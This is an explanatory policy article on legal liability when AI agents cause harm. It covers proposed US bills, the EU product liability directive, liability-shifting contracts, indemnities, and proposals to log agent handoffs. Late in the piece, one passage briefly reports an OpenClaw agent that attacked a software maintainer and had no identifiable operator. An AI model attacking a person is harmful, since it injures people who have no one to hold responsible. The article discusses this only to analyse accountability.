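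Another proposal, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with Senator Dick Durbin in 2025, would create federal product liability rules for AI. It would let a deployer ask the court to dismiss certain claims if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. If the developer had disappeared or gone bankrupt, the victim could still sue the deployer.

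### Contracts that make the customer responsible

Some developers are moving liability to their customers while Congress considers making developers liable. Dickinson Wright reports that the updated commercial terms of one large AI provider make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Contracts can also include an indemnity, a promise to reimburse the other party for outsiders' claims against it.

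Such terms are defensible because the customer chooses the task, gives the agent its passwords and decides whether a person checks the result. A provider with thousands of customers can't know which will use its model to write advertisements and which to prescribe antibiotics. If it had to insure both, the advertisers would pay part of the cost of insuring the prescribers.

The terms are harder to defend when the fault lies in the model. The customer can't inspect the training and usually can't reproduce the failure, while the provider sees similar failures across many customers. If customers pay for all of these failures, the provider has less reason to fix them. A small clinic also has little chance of negotiating different terms.

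These contracts can change who ultimately pays without reducing what the victim can claim. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm that PYMNTS quotes, says the contracts don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may scrutinise them if the party disclaiming responsibility controlled the agent in practice. The EU directive explicitly prevents companies from limiting their liability to an injured person by contract.

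An indemnity protects a supplier only as far as its customer can pay. Suppose A had promised to indemnify B for all claims. The family could still recover €90,000 from B if B's software was defective, and B would then demand the money from A. If A was bankrupt, B would recover little from A and would bear the rest of the cost, apart from anything it could recover from C.

An indemnity also makes a shared record less valuable to the indemnified company. If A will pay whatever the evidence shows, B has less reason to preserve evidence of its own mistake.

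### Should the law require traceability?

Srinivasan argues in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal that liability law still assumes an identifiable developer and a human who authorised a particular system. An agent that chooses other companies' agents while it works breaks both assumptions. Without a record of each handoff between agents, a court has no evidence for dividing fault.

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of which agent acted at each handoff, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Each agent would need a verifiable identity. Legislators would also have to choose a rule for dividing liability, such as joint liability, shares based on fault, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

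The alternative is to make companies strictly or jointly liable and let them decide how to protect themselves. In the fire example, the record saves A up to €60,000. If such a fire affects one system in 10,000 each year, A could spend up to €6 per system each year on shared logging and still break even. Company A would also know which data would help it, whereas a regulator might require hundreds of fields and miss the crucial one. The cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail shows how far a compulsory system can exceed its budget.

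Payment cards offer some support for this view. American law limits how much a cardholder can lose to fraud, so banks and card networks had good reason to develop detailed transaction records and rules for dividing the losses. But every bank in a card network agrees to the network's rules before it handles a payment, while unrelated companies whose agents interact may never agree to common rules.

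The incentive to keep a record is also weaker than it appears from A's figures, because not every company benefits from one, and B saves €30,000 without it. A can refuse to buy B's software unless B keeps logs, but a smaller customer may have to accept whatever B offers. For business losses outside the directive, the injured company usually has to prove fault, so a missing record may protect all the other companies.

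The stock market example supports Srinivasan's argument, since competing firms didn't build a complete shared audit trail until the SEC required one. The comparison is imperfect, though, because those firms were not jointly liable for a market crash and so had much less reason to build one than jointly liable firms would.

### Agents chosen at run time

Suppose A's heating agent looks for a weather forecast online and chooses an agent from company D, which A has never heard of. D's agent wrongly predicts a severe frost, and the boiler overheats.

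Joint liability helps the family if A's system was itself defective, perhaps because it relied on an unknown forecast without a safe upper limit. Whether D's agent counts as a component is less certain. For it to count as one, the directive requires A to have authorised or consented to the agent's connection with the heating system, and the recitals state that making a connection technically possible isn't enough. A could argue that it did no more than that, but the family could reply that A designed its own agent to choose such services, which is closer to consent. Courts have yet to decide the question.

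If A is liable for whatever its agent chooses, A will probably restrict the agent to suppliers that identify themselves and keep logs. This would make suppliers traceable without a separate law, but it might exclude good new suppliers that A hasn't had time to approve.

A compulsory record would show that D supplied the forecast and what it contained. The rule would work better if it applied to A as well as D, because a regulator can find A, while D may be abroad or ignore the rule. A law could forbid A's agent to accept work from anyone who doesn't provide a verifiable identity.

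Two American bills contain parts of such a system. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July. According to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, his earlier draft would prevent certain agents that act for consumers from passing their authority to other agents without the user's specific consent. It would also require the agents' providers to keep records that the user could review. *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes another bill that would require companies to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records for investigators. Neither bill's summary mentions a right for an injured outsider to see the records.

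### Insolvent and unknown suppliers

If D is identified but bankrupt, even a perfect record won't get the family compensated. Under joint liability, they can collect from A or another solvent company, provided that it is also liable. But a company with a small part in the accident may then pay for almost all of it. Small suppliers could respond by buying insurance or leaving the market.

If every liable company is bankrupt, neither approach compensates the victim. The directive allows governments to use compensation schemes in such cases, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to. Compulsory insurance would be more reliable, though insurers would want records to calculate premiums.

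Traceability matters more if D is unknown. Joint liability still lets the family recover from A, but A can't seek a contribution from a company it can't find. When nobody behind an agent is identifiable, as with the OpenClaw agent that attacked a software maintainer, there is no one to sue. A logging rule wouldn't help if the operator ignored it. Platforms that host agents or accept their messages would have to refuse agents without an identifiable operator.

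The directive already contains a milder version of this idea for ordinary goods. If a victim can't identify a manufacturer or another responsible company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one. A distributor that doesn't do so within a month becomes liable itself. The rule gives distributors a strong reason to know their suppliers, although it doesn't prescribe what records they keep.

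Legislators could apply the same rule to agents. A company whose agent hired another would have to name the other agent's operator or pay in the operator's place. This is similar to Srinivasan's proposed presumption against the coordinating agent's developer. The rule would give companies a reason to avoid unknown operators and would cost less than recording every message. But the companies would still need a record of the handoff to divide the cost fairly, because a name alone wouldn't show what the two agents had told each other.
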